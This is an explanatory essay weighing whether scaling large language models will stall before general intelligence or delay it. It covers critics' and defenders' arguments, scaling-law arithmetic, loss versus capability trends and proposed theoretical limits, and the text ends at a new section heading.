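# Is scaling language models a shortcut that will fail on the hard problems of general intelligence?

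## What the claim says and who makes it

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that learns to continue text. OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are all built on LLMs. For most of this decade, developers have improved these systems by scaling them, which means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data and more computation while keeping much the same method. Some well-known researchers think this approach will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly the ability to do the whole range of tasks that people can do or learn. A few of them also say that the industry's rush to scale LLMs has delayed AGI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expect the approach to reach AGI soon.

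### How developers make and use a language model

Take a bookkeeper who wants a program that sorts a folder of invoices by due date.

The work starts with pretraining, long before the bookkeeper is involved. Developers feed the network a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. After "payment is due within thirty", a decent model puts most of its probability on "days". The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the token that really came next a little more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it reduces the sum $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. The text contains plenty about invoices and calendars, and a lot of code that handles dates. A network that has picked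 some of this up predicts the next token better, so it can learn about these subjects without anyone setting out to teach it.

A model fresh from pretraining might respond to the bookkeeper's request by continuing it, say with three more requests in the same style. In post-training, developers teach it to answer by training it on examples of good replies and then pushing it towards replies that people rate highly. A growing share of post-training is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model generates many versions of a date-sorting program, an automatic test runs each one, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the versions that passed. The AI news outlet Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits such trial and error with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most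 of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining. After post-training, developers freeze the parameters, so the network doesn't retain details that come up while it is in use, such as the bookkeeper's odd filing habits.

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering. The model may write pages of reasoning about date formats before it produces any code, or draft ten programs and keep the best. An agent is a model running in a loop, where it opens the folder, runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. The harness is the software that carries out those actions, passes back the results and stores the model's notes.

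Thinking time and the harness change results a lot. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports one model's scores on a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. With a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, the same network scored 98.0% at low effort. Anyone who says that LLMs can or cannot do something should therefore say how much thinking time and which harness they have in mind, and people on both sides of this dispute often don't.

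### Two claims, and three strengths of one of them

The failure claim is that scaling language models will stall before reaching general intelligence. The delay claim is that concentrating on language models will make general intelligence arrive later. The same people often make both claims, sometimes in the same interview, but neither implies the other.

The failure claim and the delay claim can each be true without the other. Suppose LLMs stall permanently in 2028. By then, the money they brought in may have paid for the data centres and trained the engineers required to develop the missing idea. Without the LLM boom, that idea would have come even later, so the failure claim would be true but the delay claim false. Or suppose LLMs reach general intelligence in 2032, but a field that had pursued a wider range of approaches would have got there by another route in 2029. In that case, only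 the delay claim would be true. Because the delay claim compares the actual world with a history that never happened, no test of what LLMs can do will settle it alone.

The failure claim also comes in different strengths, and a good deal of the public argument consists of one side attacking a strong version while the other defends a weak one. It helps to give them names:

- The pretraining-only version: larger pretraining, with nothing added, will stall.
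- The full-recipe version: pretraining plus reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools will stall.
- The whole-lineage version: anything descended from LLMs will stall.

Nobody's plans would change much if the pretraining-only version of the claim turned out to be true. Every frontier model now goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the labs have in effect stopped relying on pretraining alone.

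Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is undecided about the full-recipe version. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and listed the gaps as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. In a podcast interview quoted by Transformer, he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, and said that otherwise existing techniques might scale all the way "with some innovation". Google DeepMind builds one of the leading LLMs, so it is hard to describe the dispute as industry against outsiders.

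Yann LeCun defends the whole-lineage version. LeCun shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. At Davos, he said that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence and that the field needs a completely different approach. Some of his best-known lines are milder. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" would be true even if the full recipe needed only one extra ingredient.

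In the whole-lineage version, it is hard to decide what counts as a descendant. Suppose a lab built a successful system by taking a pretrained language model, letting its parameters keep changing while in use, and training it further on video from robots. Both supporters and critics of LLMs could claim to have been right. One reasonable criterion is whether text pretraining still supplies most of what the system knows, though others are possible. It would be unfair for a critic to choose the criterion after seeing the result, or for an enthusiast to call any successful machine an LLM.

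### The argument in five premises

Different critics give different fragments of the case. Put together, it runs like this:

1. General intelligence is the ability to handle situations for which one had no preparation.
2. LLMs gain from scale mainly by covering more cases.
3. No amount of coverage suffices in an open world.
4. The missing abilities will not come from extending the same recipe. Hence the failure claim.
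5. The recipe draws money, people and openness away from the missing abilities. Hence the delay claim.

Whether premise 1 is true depends partly on how AGI is defined. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which makes premise 1 nearly true by definition. Someone who defines AGI by the share of paid work a system can do may reject the premise. A system prepared in advance for nearly every job would meet that economic definition but not ARC Prize's.

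Premise 3 is hard to deny on its own. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded the startup Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net, and that however densely it is woven, "there are always some small holes in it". In the bookkeeper example, a system that has learned what a date is can work out an invoice dated by the week of the financial year, while one that has only seen many date formats fails on the first format it hasn't seen.

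But this only hurts LLMs if they are the first kind of system, as premise 2 asserts. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 2, an empirical claim about the inner workings of networks that nobody fully understands. From outside, coverage and invention can look alike. Cao's company combines a language model with symbolic procedures (explicit rules and concepts that a program can manipulate), in the hope of getting ideas that an LLM alone could not produce. In its showcase example, the platform was asked for a printed sheet that is strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the same problem to an ordinary LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar design that looked passable to their untrained eyes. Scientists had published on butterfly-wing lattices for decades, so both answers may have come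 from the literature. This is one anecdote with no expert judging, but it shows why a striking output is little evidence for or against premise 2 unless somebody knows what material the system had already been exposed to.

Premise 4 needs separate support because either premise 2 or premise 4 can hold without the other. A model might generalise well within a single conversation and still be unable to keep anything it learned there. Or today's models might rely on coverage, but the next round of the same training might fix this. Premise 4 also comes in the same three strengths, depending on what "the same recipe" includes. It is easy to defend if that means pretraining alone, riskier if it means the full recipe, and very bold if it means the whole lineage.

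Premise 5 relies on an unstated assumption. Drawing resources away from the missing abilities causes delay only if those resources would otherwise have gone to research on them and produced results. A young physicist who joins an LLM company in 2026 might otherwise have worked on a rival theory of intelligence or gone into finance.

### Who stresses which premise, and who answers

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, is the main source for premise 1. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises his 2019 argument that general intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills from minimal experience, rather than by its performance on tasks. Chollet also made the most quoted version of the delay claim, that OpenAI set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026)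 recirculated that remark in October 2026, but it dates from 2024. *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026, Chollet said progress was running twice as fast as he had forecast, and brought forward his expected date for AGI. This doesn't retract either claim outright, because the 2026 recipe contains things the 2024 recipe lacked, and Chollet could still think that progress would have been faster by another route. But it is misleading to quote the 2024 remark as his current view of LLMs.

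LeCun has moved much less. His case rests on premise 4. He thinks LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that lets a system predict what follows from an action. In July 2026 he was still calling LLMs a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He also argues for premise 5. Kahn quotes him at Davos calling the industry "completely LLM-pilled", with everyone in Silicon Valley "digging the same trench". In a New York Times interview, summarised in NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), he argued that the emphasis on LLMs risks stalling the development of genuinely intelligent systems. LeCun now runs a company that sells the alternative, which is a reason for some caution, though he held the view when it made him unpopular at Meta.

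In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that present AI replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This version of premise 2 concedes two big exceptions, which are the fields where a machine can check an answer.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for premise 2 for nearly thirty years. Neural networks do well on cases drawn from the same mix as their training data and badly when the mix changes, a weakness known as distribution shift. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, published in October 2025, Marcus called this the core weakness of neural networks and said that reasoning models had not fixed it. He gave more ground a year later in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He accepted reports that the model was a genuine advance and found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that it writes out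 symbolic models of its surroundings, since he had long campaigned for systems that combine neural networks with symbols. He still considered it an open question how robust this ability is. His position differs from LeCun's. A language model that learns to build and use symbolic models would count against the whole-lineage version of the failure claim, but Marcus could welcome it.

Richard Sutton sides with the critics, although he wrote "The Bitter Lesson", the 2019 essay that advocates of scaling like to cite. Its thesis is that general methods which exploit computation beat attempts to build in human knowledge. One can accept that thesis and still object to LLMs, because they get most of their knowledge from human writing. Marcus reports that Sutton agreed with his criticisms in September 2025. Sutton's former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning,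 is now betting over a billion dollars of investors' money on systems that learn by trial and error without imitating any human data. This is also a version of premise 4, but the missing ability is learning by trial and error, not the one LeCun identifies.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds premise 4 in its mildest form. Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Those computers exist because of LLMs, and this judgement about where the next gains lie doesn't commit Sutskever to the view that LLMs are a mistake.

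The most direct reply to premise 2 comes from Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, in a public debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a rule as simple as "leave more offspring" produced eyes and brains. He argued that a simple training target likewise doesn't limit a model to simple abilities. He pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and to studies of their internal circuits which suggest that they develop pathways for calculation that nobody programmed. He also saw no sign of saturation. The evolution comparison shows that premise 2 doesn't follow from the training method, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. The Olympiad evidence again comes from a field with checkable answers.

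Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds mostly with forecasts. Kahn reports that at Davos, Amodei predicted AI would take over everything software developers do within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. If the second forecast comes true with methods close to today's, premise 4 will be hard to defend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in September 2026, greeting GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Brockman was describing how people may look back on the moment, and that OpenAI did not declare that the model had met any definition of AGI. ARC Prize, whose test produced the most impressive result, said the same week that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

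In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled a post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a jab at people who still use "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for language models from 2021. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it reveals little about AGI, because Alpöge guided the work for months and it depended on Lean and a library of formal mathematics built by hundreds of people, which have no counterpart in medicine or business. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers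 of AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree more here than they seem to. Both link the success to having a way to check the model's work. They disagree about how much of the world can be checked this way, and about whether skill a model gains where checks exist carries over to where they don't. The bookkeeper can test the sorting program, but has no test for whether to send a stern letter to a loyal client who always pays late, or at least none that gives a result in time to train a model on.

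### What researchers at large think

The famous names may not be representative of AI researchers. In one widely cited survey, conducted in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports these figures. People still cite them as current opinion, although the survey took place about eighteen months before GPT-6 Astra and twenty months before the Riemann proof.

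The wording is also ambiguous. In early 2025, "current approaches" could mean larger pretraining alone or could include the reasoning models that were then new, so respondents who held either the pretraining-only or the full-recipe version of the failure claim might have chosen the same answer. The result does not support the whole-lineage version, since a researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect the remaining ideas to be additions to LLMs. Voss's reasons for the pessimism, diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data, are not among the five premises. They are worries about running out of supplies, which would stop even a sound method.

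## What has been scaled, and how much of the progress it explains

One of the worries that Voss lists, diminishing returns from hardware, has a formula behind it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this curve to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

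$L$ is the average loss per token, which pretraining reduces. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because a writer's choice of words is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from too small a network, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the measurements. The exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast the two extra losses shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

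Both terms shrink slowly. Halving $A/N^a$ requires doubling $N^a$, so $N$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/a}$, which is 7.7 times as many parameters with the original $a = 0.34$. With the original $b = 0.28$, halving the data term takes 11.9 times as much text. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so halving both terms takes about 91 times the computation. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the measurements from the published plots and found that the original constants fitted them badly. With their exponents, $a = 0.3478$ and $b = 0.3658$, halving both terms takes 7.3 times the parameters, 6.7 times the text and about 49 times the computation.

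To test the formula, Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Under the original constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, of which about 0.25 is reducible. Training with 91 times the computation would lower the loss to 1.81. The probability the model assigns to the right next token would rise from about 14% to about 16%, as a geometric average.

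A small drop in the average loss over all tokens can hide a large gain in one skill. Suppose one token in ten thousand depends on a particular skill, such as handling leap years in the bookkeeper's sorting program, and training raises the model's probability for that token from 1% to 90%. The program goes from broken to working, while the average loss falls by 0.00045.

So nobody can tell from a lower loss which abilities a model has gained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improve reliably with scale. They also cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even across different architectures, if they share the same pretraining data. Loss can therefore rank models trained on the same data fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what they will be able to do. When OpenAI published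 its own loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### Why some people expected scale to be enough

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues from the history of AI that search and learning eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded what linguists knew about words and the vocal tract, and computer vision followed the same pattern. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so search and learning keep improving after the initial benefit of built-in knowledge has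 run out.

Sutton's argument supports a class of methods. The scaling hypothesis is the bolder claim that one of them, training a large network to predict data, will be enough if the network is made bigger. Its best evidence was a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that loss fell along smooth power laws, some of them across more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2022 the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) presents that line as typical of the mood. One can accept all of Sutton's history and still doubt de Freitas's claim. Sutton himself ends by asking for systems that can discover things as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered.

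OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still holds a version of the hypothesis. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

### What the labs scaled, and when

Labs scaled pretraining first. Kaplan's 2020 fit implied that parameters should grow much faster than data, so for two years labs built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann's team then found that the two should grow together. These scaling laws are curves fitted to experiments, and a small error in the fit can lead labs across the industry to train models of the wrong size.

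Then, at OpenAI at least, pretraining nearly stopped improving. Pachocki's figures cover thirteen models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code, and Mowshowitz notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models became far more capable over those years all the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's own curves (he is now that company's chief science officer) and set loss beside a general measure of ability. The measure is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the values behind his charts:

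| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 comfortably beat GPT-4.5, the company's large pretraining run, even though their underlying networks were worse predictors. Their advantage came from reinforcement learning on checkable problems and from writing out long reasoning before answering. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all have a loss of 0.279, but their index rises from 130 to 140.5.

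In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. On this reading, each lab sped up once, because it started to scale something new.

Agents were the third thing to grow. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, roughly divides the roles: pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. A model that works for hours, running programs and reading their output, uses far more computation than one that answers a question. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity itself grew by a factor of 2.6.

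Progress in pretraining sped up again in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The sample is also entirely code, so putting more code into the training mix would lower the loss without improving the model at much else. But an artefact in OpenAI's sample wouldn't explain why the curve also steepens in Anthropic's separate measurements of its own models, where loss fell from 0.279 for the Sonnet models to 0.250 in April 2026, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

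### The wall

People who reported a "wall" were noticing this flat stretch. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, later released as GPT-4.5, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters the same month that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws are not physical laws.

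Marcus had predicted this in a 2022 essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall", and took the reports as vindication. His strongest example was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025 after training it with fifteen times the computation of Grok 2. Marcus found that it invented an earthquake in Montana and failed to label the parts of a bicycle. He granted that longer reasoning would help for a while, but expected the benefit to be limited to mathematics and coding, where a lab can generate unlimited verified examples. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, written after the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in late 2025, he called for a turn to world models, causal reasoning and neurosymbolic AI, the mix of neural networks and symbols that he has long favoured.

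Grok 3 is weaker evidence that scaling has hit a wall than it looks. Under the Hoffmann formula, fifteen times the computation, split optimally between parameters and data, lowers the reducible loss by 34% with the original constants or 38% with the re-fit. A model that improves on its predecessor but still makes silly mistakes is roughly what one should expect if the law holds. Strictly speaking, a wall would mean that the loss had fallen less than the formula predicts. Marcus's examples are stronger evidence on a different question, whether falling loss ever makes models reliable.

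The OpenAI figures also suggest that the flat stretch in loss was partly the company's choice. When it built a much bigger base model, GPT-4.5, the loss dropped from 0.904 to 0.876. Scaling up pretraining still improved prediction, but reinforcement learning was adding more ability.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever declared a return to the age of research, doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and pointed out that pretraining data is finite. Some days later he clarified online that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. Continued improvement therefore doesn't refute him, because models could get better every year without ever reaching general intelligence.

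The curve did keep rising. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 149, GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 179.4, and an unreleased Anthropic model reached 186.3 in November 2026. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as sold, so the gap between the companies means little.) In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes the irony that Epoch dates the start of the faster trend to 2024, when talk of the wall was spreading. The reports of a wall were fairly accurate about OpenAI's pretraining, but within months they proved wrong as a forecast of what models would be able to do.

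### Is scale the cause?

Scaling in the strict sense, with much the same method throughout, may not be the main source of recent progress. Kaplan, the person most associated with scaling laws, now writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress here means anything that gets more out of the same computation, such as better data, architectures or training procedures. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed the same thing, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms.

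For comparison, a December 2026 note from Our World in Data gives an estimate of about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations for GPT-6 Astra, the highest on record. If both numbers are right, two companies have reached similar levels with amounts of compute that may differ by a factor of nine or more. The $10^{26}$ limit includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, but "most" is imprecise, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the limit.

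Outside estimates make the split more even. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, where a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. Because models take overlapping sets of tests, they could compare an old model with a new one even when no single test suits both. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three lower estimates, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. Based on the figures in the Our World in Data note, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

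The two factors multiply, so it is natural to divide the credit between them using logarithms. If efficiency grows threefold a year, better methods account for $\ln 3 / (\ln 3 + \ln 4.3)$, or 43%, of the combined growth. If it grows sixfold, they account for 55%. These shares are rough because the 4.3 covers all sorts of AI systems over sixteen years, and about half of the notable models have no compute figure. McCandlish says that outsiders have usually overestimated the computation behind Claude, which would raise the share due to methods.

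Even this split between ideas and hardware is too clean. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements pay off only in large training runs. In his invented example, a new architecture saves 10% at $10^{20}$ operations and makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. There is then no good way to decide whether the idea or the hardware deserves the credit. Finding ideas also takes hardware, because researchers have to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computation to the power 0.45. Kaplan agrees that computation remains perhaps the most important resource. Its use has shifted from the final training run to earlier experiments, synthetic data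 production and reinforcement learning.

How much scale explains also depends on the ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 sets of model weights released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate how well the best post-trained models do for a given amount of pretraining computation. The researchers fitted a curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks the curve hardly moved, so pretraining computation predicted the attainable score to within a couple of percentage points of coverage. In mathematics, the attainable score at the same computation kept rising. Models with no post-training were already close to the best post-trained ones on tests that rely heavily on knowledge, but well below them in mathematics and instruction-following. Knowledge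 therefore seems to come from scaling pretraining, and a good part of reasoning from what labs have learned to do afterwards. The study covers mainly openly released models, which are smaller than the frontier ones.

A critic can fairly say that scale alone did not get the field this far, which supports the pretraining-only version of the failure claim. But the same evidence undermines any argument that extrapolates from a fixed method. The formula describes how quickly returns diminish if methods stay the same, and new ideas in language modeling have had the same effect each year as multiplying the hardware by three to six. To support the full-recipe version, a critic would have to argue that those ideas will run out, or that they are all improvements of the wrong kind.

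### Who gets the credit when a model uses tools

Marcus also argues, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), that the recent successful models are no longer the kind of system he criticised. A code interpreter carries out explicit instructions on variables exactly, whatever their values. This is the symbol manipulation that Marcus has long said neural networks lack. On this view, a model that passes a long multiplication to Python, or a proof to Lean, is a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic system. If its scores fall without the interpreter, the symbolic system was contributing to them. Marcus extends the argument to GPT-6 Astra, and is pleased that it writes symbolic models of its surroundings.

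Defenders of LLMs can answer that the same trained network decides when to write code, writes it, and uses the error messages to fix bugs. Python dates from 1991 and contains nothing about invoices, and OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, could not do bookkeeping even if connected to it. The network is what has changed since then, through pretraining and reinforcement learning. Nobody hand-built rules for each subject, as the older symbolic tradition did. An interpreter provides general-purpose computation, which is what Sutton recommended using. Lean's mathematical library is a harder case for this reply, since people did write that knowledge down in symbols.

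I don't think—

so a neutral referee might begin—that there is a right way to divide this credit. Take away either part and the result disappears. It is easier to say which part has to improve to produce the next gain, and so far that has mostly been the network, because the interpreter has hardly changed.

The label matters less to the failure claim than the intensity of the argument suggests. The claim that pretraining alone will fail still stands under either label, since one side says symbols were necessary and the other says reinforcement learning was. The full recipe already includes tools, so a tool-using model's success is evidence against the claim that the full recipe will fail, whatever the model is called. Marcus could fall back on a narrower claim, that pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning will stall without any outside program. This may be true, but no lab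 plans to work that way.

Tool-using models belong to the LLM family if the criterion is whether text pretraining supplies most of what a system knows, though a strict reading of "hybrid" would exclude them. By the pretraining criterion, a tool-using model that reached general intelligence would refute the whole-lineage version without contradicting Marcus. The hybrid argument doesn't support LeCun's position, because he thinks LLMs lack a world model, and a Python interpreter doesn't contain one.

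### Arguments for a permanent limit

Some writers have tried to show that a limit must exist. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, against training computation, and finds that the curve flattens near 95%. Each tenfold increase in computation soon adds only a point or two. This result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Shukla anchors the curve to two models and uses 0.34 as the exponent for computation, but in Hoffmann's formula, where he got it, 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters. (The matching exponent for computation is $ab/(a+b)$, about 0.15.) The curve also has to flatten because scores cannot exceed 100%. And Shukla treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI, although by his own figures reaching it takes about as much computation as Claude 4.1 had already used.

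Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a proper theorem. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the correct output. The reliability ceiling is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. A model works only from the prompt, and processing cannot create information that was not there, so no model of any size can exceed $R^*$.

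The theorem is sound, but it is about missing information. For a formal proof or a fully specified program, the prompt determines what counts as correct, and the ceiling is 1. When the bookkeeper asks for a letter to the client who always pays late, the ceiling is lower because the prompt leaves out the client's history. Majumdar distinguishes this kind of gap, which more context or a search tool can close, from a subjective gap, which nothing can close because the right answer depends on taste. A human assistant given the same one-line request would face the same ceiling, so a bound would have to hold for language models but not for people to support the claim that scaling will fail.

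Another part of Majumdar's analysis applies only to models that write one token after another. Early mistakes feed into later text, and in long outputs where distant parts depend on each other, the accumulated error cannot fall below a certain level. This result comes closer to supporting the critics, but it assumes that nothing corrects the errors along the way. Majumdar also proves that a perfect checker, consulted at intervals, can limit the errors. A set of tests comes close to being that checker for the sorting program, but the bookkeeper would have to read every draft of the letter.

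## Skill, generalisation and intelligence told apart

Good tests can show that the bookkeeper's sorting program works, but not how the model wrote it. The model may have learned thousands of programs that do nearly the same job, or it may have worked out something new from what it knows about dates. Under premise 1, only working out something new counts as general intelligence, but the leading definitions of AGI differ on whether this is required.

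### Chollet's measure

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from how efficiently the system acquires that skill. Developers can raise skill as much as they like by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. A high score is therefore weak evidence about a system unless we know what knowledge and data went into it.

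Chollet therefore adjusts the score for three things. Priors are what the system knew before it began to practise. Experience is what it got from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from anything the practice cases would have prepared it for. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

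The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over the different courses of training a system might go through. It expresses everything in terms of program length, starting from the shortest program that does the task well. Priors are the share of that program's information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it picks up during training. A million copies of one invoice therefore count for hardly more than one copy. Difficulty is how much of the full solution is missing from the shortest program that handles the practice cases. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the formula can guide fair comparisons but can't provide exact measurements.

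Chollet also grades how far a system generalises. A system with local generalisation can handle new examples from a familiar mix, such as this month's invoices from the usual suppliers. Broad generalisation covers a family of tasks, including situations the developers didn't foresee. A program with this ability could move to another firm and handle a supplier who bills by voice message. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met, as when the bookkeeper takes over a vineyard. The problem has to be new to the developers too, because a developer who foresees it can build in the answer. ARC Prize includes this condition in its explanation of AGI.

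### Two systems with the same score

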